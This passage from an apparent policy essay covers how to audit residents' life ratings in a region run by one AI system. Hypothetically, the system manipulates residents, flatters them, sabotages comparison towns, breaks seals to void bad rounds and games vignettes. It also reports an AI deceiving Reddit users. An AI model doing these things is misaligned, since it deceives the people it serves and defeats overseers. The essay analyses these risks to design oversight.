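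The body should therefore look for tools with different histories as well as different makers. It might store some computers built before the system existed, borrow others from abroad, and have each one compute the fingerprint of the same file. It can add up 300 ratings with pencil and paper.

### Depending on the party you report on

A tenant may be afraid to complain even when nobody can alter her form or find out who wrote it. She can't be certain that the secrecy will hold, and if the system provides her home, income and medical care, she has a lot to lose. Answering an honest 3 instead of an untrue 8 would lower the average of 2,000 ratings by only 0.0025 points, and many people wouldn't take even a 1% risk of losing their home for that.

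A witness may also fear what the combined results could lead to. If she needs dialysis, she might worry that a bad average would make ministers replace the system and leave her clinic in chaos for a month. Keeping her identity secret can't remove that fear, because the system could be replaced without anyone identifying her.

A designer should treat this tenant's dependence as coercion, although the term is a stretch when no one has threatened her. Her dependence has the same effect on her testimony, and the system could exploit it without saying anything to her.

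*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that dependence of this kind could spread through a whole society without any AI trying to seize power. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need taxpayers, workers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over the work, that reason weakens. The paper gives the present-day example of the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can therefore listen less to its citizens.

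They also think that obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI profits and supports everyone with the money, people have an income, but the government gains economic leverage over them. In the region, residents who no longer work or pay taxes couldn't strike or withhold anything the system needs. Their reports would be one of their few remaining means of influence, and they would have good reason to keep those reports polite.

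Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) doubts that events would go this way. It finds no real argument that AI systems would collude against people, and expects many competing systems with "checks and balances". This objection doesn't apply to a region where one system already runs everything, but it suggests a remedy. If different systems ran the housing office and the clinic, a tenant could complain about her landlord without worrying that it would affect her medical care.

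*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would still own capital and could tax AI, so convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment need either misaligned AI or a small group of humans who end up with the power. It makes little difference to the tenant whether she fears the system or the few people who control it. Income from capital would help her only if she could collect it without going through either.

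According to the same critique, society could respond to gradual problems as they appear. But it would have to hear about them first, and frightened witnesses may not report them. *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* argues against counting on another institution to step in, because all institutions would be losing their reliance on people at once. For example, a tribunal could not protect tenants from the housing office if the same system ran both.

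Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People organize, resist and change their minds. Resentful residents might even say their lives are worse than they are, so dependence needn't always raise ratings. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough to keep correcting themselves. The case of the Chilean farm workers shows that dependence could distort people's choices long before AI, but also that secrecy can help people who are still dependent.

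The body could measure the fear directly. It would choose 500 of the 2,000 witnesses by lottery and show each of them, on arrival in the interview room, a guarantee from a fund outside the region. The fund would replace their home, income and care for five years if the system withdrew them for any reason. The other witnesses would get the same guarantee after their interviews.

A comparison of this size could reliably detect a gap of about 0.3 points. If witnesses who saw the guarantee first gave lower ratings, fear was probably raising the other witnesses' ratings. A result with no gap would be harder to interpret, because some witnesses might not believe the guarantee, and others might be so pleased with it that they rated their lives higher.

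### What protected statistical offices

The independent body would resemble a national statistical office, which depends on a government for money and staff but sometimes has to publish figures that embarrass that government.

In January 2007, Argentina's finance minister replaced the head of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute, with one of her former advisers. Staff went on strike in March over what they called manipulation, and between 13 and 19 people lost their jobs that year, according to GlobalCapital's *Argentine voters elected a new president last week*. INDEC put 2007 inflation at 8.5%. Private economists put it at around 20%, according to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, and dissident INDEC staff thought it was even higher.

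These outside estimates exposed the official figures, and the government tried to suppress them. The American Statistical Association protested that the government was targeting people who tried to provide reliable numbers, and Business Insider's *The IMF Has Put Argentina On The Road To The Worst Punishment* reports that it fined statisticians who contradicted INDEC. In February 2013, the International Monetary Fund formally censured Argentina over its data. INDEC later recovered its reputation, but before it did, according to the Wilson Center, ideologues had replaced its career statisticians.

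A government can also influence the figures by controlling the method. INDEC planned to switch in February 2026 from a price index based on a 2004 basket to one based on what households bought in 2017 and 2018. Days before the first release, the institute's head resigned and the economy minister postponed the new index indefinitely, saying it made virtually no difference (MercoPress, 2026). Before the release, Otaola reported for Reuters that the government expected inflation of around 2.5% for January, while market sources expected about 3.2% under the new method.

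INDEC then published an inflation figure of 2.9% using the old method, according to Fortune's *Argentina's 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity, economists say* (2026). The figure was unwelcome, so INDEC had not simply published what the government wanted. But a check of the records would have found nothing wrong either way, because every price could be accurate while the basket of goods was out of date. The regional body should therefore announce its questions, methods and publication dates well in advance, and nobody outside it should be able to postpone them.

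In the United States, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, on August 1, 2025. The bureau had just reported weak job growth and revised its earlier figures, and Trump said the numbers were "rigged". Mutikani (2026) notes that he offered no evidence.

The law gave McEntarfer little protection because it sets the commissioner's term at four years "unless sooner removed", as quoted in the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025*. The bureau's procedures protected the figures better. The commissioner has no role in producing the job estimates and doesn't see them until shortly before their release, according to the association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics, August–November 2025* (2025). Career staff continued the work under an acting head, and the Senate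 confirmed a career economist, Brett Matsumoto, a year later.

Heidi Shierholz, a former Labor Department economist quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, thinks whistleblowers would expose any real meddling, but she worries more about withheld funding and lost public trust. Even without meddling, people can stop believing an office's honest figures, or the office can lose too many staff to produce good ones.

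A fixed term does very little for the region if the system or its ministers can cut it short. The body's head should be removable only for misconduct, after a public hearing, and the body should receive its budget several years in advance from a source the system doesn't manage. The law should also protect anyone who runs a rival survey. Whistleblowers can't be the main safeguard, because an office that automates most of its work has few people left to notice that something is wrong.

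### Full independence, or tampering that gets noticed

Avoiding the system's services altogether would not guarantee the body's full independence, because its clerks and couriers live in the region and may need its hospitals. Doing without those services is nearly practical for a panel of 2,000, using paper forms, hand counts and couriers on foot. In *The case of INDEC in Argentina shows that statistical neutrality is an unachievable ideal*, Itzcovich (2017), a former director of INDEC, argues that statistics have to evolve with policy. His argument supports publishing the choices behind a figure but doesn't justify false figures.

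Election researchers ask for less. They accept that officials will use tools they can't fully trust, as long as any change to the result leaves evidence. One advantage of this approach is that many places already use it, though against human opponents.

Even this may be too much to expect. Jamroga and colleagues note that a new forensic method could make a voting system software-independent when it wasn't before. By the same reasoning, a new way of forging handwriting could end that independence, and the auditors might not know.

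The body could keep the panel of 2,000 as separate from the system as possible, use ordinary computers with paper checks for the larger survey, and compare the results. A large difference would show that something had gone wrong in one of them, even if each had passed its own checks.

If a broken seal cancels a round of testimony, a system that expects bad results can break the seals on purpose. Jamroga and colleagues raise a related concern about false alarms, since a voting system that rejected every result would satisfy the original definition of software independence. The body should therefore never cancel a round just because a check has failed. It should use the carbon copies if they are intact, and otherwise send interviewers back to the same witnesses within days.

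## Protecting people's judgment before they testify

Suppose a public lottery picks a care-home resident to testify. She answers a neutral question in a closed room, sincerely rating her life at 8 out of 10. Her paper form matches the digital record, and nobody who could punish her knows what she said. But she would have rated the same life at 5 ten years ago, before the system began running her clinic, choosing her news and keeping her company in the evenings.

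The safeguards described so far can't catch this, because they protect her report only once the lottery picks her. How much this matters depends on how far a system can change people by talking to them and whether the change is bad for them.

### How persuasive AI is now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then spent about 14 minutes in a text chat with an AI or a human who tried to change their view, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

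| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

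The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Even so, no human's estimated effect was larger than the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. A typical debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with the size of the shift, though this doesn't show that the claims caused it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about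 equally associated with persuasion. When more of the claims were false, people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, which tested behaviour, people talked to an AI or a professional canvasser about the charity Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective. Clark's summary in *Import AI 462* is of the paper's first version, which reported that the AI was nearly three times as effective.

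Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had earlier tested 19 models on 707 political issues in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. There too, giving people more information did more to persuade them than tailoring arguments to them. But the tailoring used little more than people's attitudes and demographics, and the regional system would know far more about them.

In 2025, *Nature* published similar experiments on elections. Researchers randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that the conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video ads did, and that relevant facts again seemed to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the effects at several times those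 of typical political ads.

Telling people they are talking to a machine may not protect them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought a human had written them. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people in pilot studies had said that an AI can't really hold an opinion or change it, so arguing seemed to have little point.

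### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to ordinary life. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research group Forethought, estimates that present-day AI falls between the median human and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include winning attention, building relationships and deceiving people. Linch accepts that AI beats experts in controlled experiments but gives more weight to how little influence it seems to have had elsewhere.

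Some of the evidence in that article supports the opposite conclusion. Researchers from Zurich secretly had an AI post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI was apparently more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users. It also lied freely, for instance by posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor.

Simon expects several bottlenecks to limit AI's influence. Getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. Participants in experiments are paid to listen, whereas a campaign first has to get voters to listen. In Tadepalli's example from the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign's chatbots replied. If each had moved 12.9 points, about as much as people did in the experiments, the average for all the targeted voters would have moved only 0.2 points.

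Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated ads and then performed worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because most of that money bought ads rather than conversations, and many other things can explain an error in the polls.

People's limited attention does little to protect the region. A tenant can ignore a text from a campaign, but she has to answer the system when it asks about her boiler, her prescription or her son's homework. If she also talks to a companion device every evening, the system gets more of her attention than any canvasser does.

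### From political opinions to feelings

None of these models is a superintelligence, so the results can't show how persuasive one would be. A cleverer system might not need to say much, because it could pick the one remark that will change a particular person's mind. But there may be a limit to how much anyone's views will change in 14 minutes. The experiments also involved strangers, so they provide almost no evidence of what a trusted companion could do over ten years.

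They also did not test whether an AI can change how people rate their own lives. A resident has direct evidence about her evenings but not about tax policy, so she should be harder to persuade about her evenings. But no fact-checker can help her if she is misled, and many people are unsure how satisfied they are.

The closest evidence is about personal dilemmas. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 Americans considered decisions such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. People became more confident in their choice when an AI agreed with them, but they didn't become significantly less confident when it disagreed. The dilemmas were hypothetical and each person saw only one reply. Still, a system might be able to get higher ratings without contradicting anyone, by warmly agreeing whenever a resident said something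 cheerful and changing the subject when she complained.

One conversation may also affect how people judge subjects it didn't cover. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports on experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about a recent shooting. The results suggest that talking to a chatbot that challenged their reasoning could make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about later events. That would be good, but a system could use the same effect to teach residents to look for an innocent explanation whenever something goes wrong in the home.

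Like the writers in the co-writing experiments, experts may not notice how much an AI has influenced them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in data analysis to work with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At each of four decisions, a coin toss determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. More than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

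### Content with little

People can also become content with very little without anyone persuading them. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, a preference formed because better options are out of reach.

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, health officials surveyed widows and widowers near Calcutta. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but fewer than 3% of the widows did. Widows in India were a particularly deprived group, and the economist Amartya Sen used the survey to argue against relying on people's own assessments. A system that relied on reported health would have put the widowers ahead of the widows for help.

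But adaptation does not always distort judgment. A man who loses a leg may be miserable for a year, then take up the cello and report truthfully that his life is good. Philosophers have suggested several ways to distinguish his case from the widows'.

Elster contrasts the fox in the fable, whose desires change without his noticing, with people who deliberately reshape their desires. He suggests that such people tend to think more highly of what they have, while the fox thinks less of what he can't get. The cellist passes this test, but a resident who says that visitors were always a nuisance may not. A skilful system could defeat the test by teaching her to praise her quiet evenings instead.

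Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in an Indian desert village who had no reliable clean water and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. They protested only after a government programme gave them some idea of what they could expect. Nussbaum judges such lives by what people have, using a list of things everyone should be able to have, including health, safety and friendship. It would be hard for a system to talk people out of such a list, but somebody has to write it, and residents may reasonably disagree with it.

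Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against treating deprived people as if they can't think for themselves. A woman who gives her husband the best food may be making a sensible bargain in a bad situation. Khader counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and is likely to change in better conditions. She thinks outsiders should discuss such a preference with the person who holds it rather than overrule her.

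An independent auditor could try something similar in the care homes. Suppose 100 residents say they don't miss evening visits from staff. The auditor could offer them all a free month of visits, then ask whether they want to continue. If 70 of them do, their earlier contentment was a poor guide to what would be good for them.

This test is imperfect because the visits might also change people's standards. In 2006, Dylan Smith and colleagues found that people who had once had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, rated life with one lower than people who still had one. Both groups knew what it was like, so we can't assume that people judge their old lives more accurately once they have left them.

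It seems safest to treat high and low ratings differently. A resident's contentment, even if sincere, shouldn't excuse the home for leaving her hungry or alone. If she is unhappy, somebody should find out why, even if the records show she has everything on the list. When ratings rise but nothing else about people's lives has improved, auditors should record the rise as unexplained, not as a success.

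### Limits on speech and time away

The most direct protection is to limit how much the system says. A cap is easy to check, because auditors can count words without deciding which are manipulative. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, slowing and shortening the AI's messages removed about 30% of its persuasive effect, but the AI was still roughly as persuasive as a coached debating champion. A cap alone would therefore be poor protection for residents who each have such a system as a companion.

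A cap should therefore cover the total time the system spends talking to each person, across every device and service. The system should also never discuss the survey, or how satisfied other people are. Emergencies and medical advice need an exception, which the system could abuse. The cap would also sometimes block persuasive information that people need to know. It also wouldn't limit nonverbal influence, such as the system choosing who sits next to whom at dinner.

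Time away from the system would let some of its influence wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

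If the AI's effect faded at a steady rate over ten months, it halved about every 3.6 months. Suppose a resident talks to the AI once a month, each conversation raises her life rating by 0.1 points, and the effects add up and fade at this rate. After a few years, her rating will be about 0.57 points too high just after each conversation. Three months without contact would reduce this to 0.32, and ten months to 0.08. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up like this, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the question as one for future research.

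A weekend's break before the interview would achieve almost nothing, while a ten-month break would change the life the resident is supposed to describe. If the companion device really does improve her evenings, she will have lost that benefit by the time anyone asks. Three months seems a reasonable compromise for a small group of witnesses, as long as human staff take over the services they need. The interviewer could ask about the months before the break as well as the past week, although the witnesses would have to rely on memory. A break is also much less likely to undo what someone learned at school.

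### Reports from before the system arrived

The independent body could interview several thousand residents before the system takes over and store their reports outside the region. If a resident rated her life at 5 in that interview and later rates it at 8, an auditor can at least see that something has changed.

When a witness rates her life higher than she did before, the two ratings alone can't show whether her life got better or her standards fell. Political scientists use anchoring vignettes to separate these explanations. The interviewer describes an invented person and asks the witness to rate that person's life on the same scale. In a 2004 study by Gary King and colleagues, people in China reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did. When the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the same invented people, the order reversed.

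Suppose the vignette describes a woman who sees her family once a month and spends most evenings alone.

| | Before the system | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| The resident's rating of her own life | 5 | 8 |
| Her rating of the woman in the vignette | 3 | 6 |
| Difference | 2 | 2 |

Her rating of her life has risen by 3 points, but so has her rating of the life in the vignette, which hasn't changed. The simplest explanation is that she now expects less. If her rating of the vignette had stayed at 3, it would be more likely that her life, or at least her view of it, had improved. The system could defeat the method by changing only how she sees her own life, or by learning what the vignettes are and talking about women like the one described. The body should therefore write many vignettes and keep most of them secret.

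The early reports shouldn't become the standard for how people ought to feel, because people change for good reasons and some of their old standards may have been too low. The reports also get less useful with time. In thirty years, many residents will have been born after the system arrived, so they will have given no early reports.

### Talking without the system

People who discuss their lives together may notice things that none of them would have mentioned alone. A resident who blames herself for being lonely may change her mind when six others describe evenings like hers. The independent body could bring small groups together for a day, away from all devices, before some of the interviews.

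The system can influence a group's discussion even when it isn't in the room. The specialists in Herdagdelen and colleagues' study repeated an AI's arguments without mentioning where they came from. Eight residents who have all heard the same reassuring explanation from the system could do the same, and each would then hear it from seven people she trusts. Group members can also talk each other into a complaint or go along with whoever is most confident.

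Each witness should therefore give one report before the discussion and another afterwards. The body could choose by lottery which witnesses attend, so that auditors can separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of being asked twice. Including someone from another region who has never dealt with the system would also help, because that person can ask why nobody visits any more. If ratings fall after such discussions, people may have been expecting too little beforehand, or one gloomy speaker may have influenced the rest. Auditors could distinguish these explanations by checking whether ratings fall in most groups.

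### Keeping some people out of contact

An unexposed comparison group consists of people whom the body keeps from contact with the system so that auditors can compare their reports with everyone else's. Their reports are a practical substitute for what people would have said if nobody had ever switched the system on. Members have to be chosen by lottery, because people who choose to avoid the system probably differ from others in other ways.

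The two groups should receive the same services. If only the exposed group has repaired flats, their reports will be higher because their housing is better. Suppose that people with neither repairs nor contact average 6.0, people whose flats were repaired by human staff average 6.5, and people who have both the repairs and contact with the system average 7.5. The repairs then account for 0.5 points and contact with the system for 1.0. That 1.0 may still include some real benefit, such as enjoyable conversation.

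Unexposed people also have friends, and influence can reach them second-hand. This is called spillover. If contact with the system shifts people's ratings by δ, and a share s of that shift reaches the unexposed group, the gap that auditors see is:

gap = (1 - s) × δ

Suppose the system has raised ratings by 1.0 point and 60% of this reaches the unexposed group through friends. Their ratings rise by 0.6, so the gap is only 0.4. The number of witnesses needed to detect it also grows. With the same formula that gave the sample sizes for comparing AI and human interviewers, and a standard deviation of 2:

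| Share that spills over | Gap that auditors see | Witnesses needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 63 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 390 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 6,270 |

If auditors knew the share was 60%, they could divide the gap of 0.4 by 0.4 (1 minus the share) and recover the true shift of 1.0. But if they assume 60% when the share is really 80%, they will see a gap of 0.2, divide it by 0.4, and estimate a shift of 0.5, half the true size.

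Researchers can measure spillover by assigning whole towns to different groups. In a French trial of help for young jobseekers, published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues randomly divided 235 local areas into groups in which none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible people would be offered help. The results showed that some of the gains came at the expense of jobseekers who hadn't been offered help.

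In the region, the body could keep the system out of 20 towns and let it talk to a random half of the people in 20 others. Suppose the average is 6.5 in the towns without the system, and in the other towns it is 7.5 among people who talked to it and 7.1 among people who didn't. Auditors can then see that testimony shifted by 1.0 in the first group and that 0.6 spilled over to the second. With 100 witnesses per group in each town, and towns that naturally differ by about 0.3 points, auditors could reliably detect a shift of about 0.3.

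A system that knows which towns are untouched could interfere with them. It could delay their food deliveries to make life without the system look worse, or send their residents cheerful letters from relatives elsewhere. The body would have to watch for both and should keep supplies to these towns out of the system's control as far as possible.

### Objections to comparison groups

Keeping people away from a useful system may harm them. If it has cured a cancer, nobody should go without the cure for the sake of a survey. But the comparison requires only that the system not talk to these people, and human doctors can give them the same drug. The body could introduce services that only the system can provide in some towns later than in others. In the late 1990s, Mexico introduced a programme of cash payments in 320 randomly chosen villages and made 186 others wait about 18 months, which gave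 researchers a comparison group. Residents should also be free to leave an untouched town. The body should count those who do, since those who stay may be the people who least wanted the system.

Even with the same medicine, people in towns without contact with the system will gradually come to live differently from everyone else. After twenty years, they may have different jobs, jokes and expectations, any of which could explain a gap in ratings. The best solution is to use two kinds of comparison group. A few towns go without contact for the long term, while other people take turns living without it for a year or two. The second group will be more like everyone else but will still have some of the system's influence. If both groups rate their lives lower than exposed people do, it is harder to attribute the gap only to changes in the long-term towns.

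The most serious objection is that a powerful enough system leaves nobody unexposed. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such an AI could target a person's close allies and nearly all the information she sees, so she might be unable to avoid it even if she tried. The regional system sets rents, shapes the school curriculum and affects which businesses survive. People in an untouched town still watch films made elsewhere and marry people who grew up with the system. As spillover approaches 100%, the gap approaches zero, and the comparison will seem to show that the system has no influence even though it has influenced everybody.

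Auditors should therefore never treat a small gap as proof that people's judgment is intact. A gap can still be useful evidence that the system is influencing people, and if spillover pushes ratings in the same direction, the true effect is at least as large as the gap. Auditors could also compare towns with very little, some and a great deal of contact with the system. If ratings rise steadily with contact, they can use the trend to estimate ratings at zero contact, though this would be a guess about a condition that no longer exists anywhere.

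Regions that the system doesn't run would make a better comparison, but they differ in many other ways, and the comparison ends if the system expands into them. The system can't influence the reports and vignettes from before it arrived, provided that the paper copies are safe. These records and the untouched towns have to be in place before the system starts, because neither can be created once it has reached everyone.
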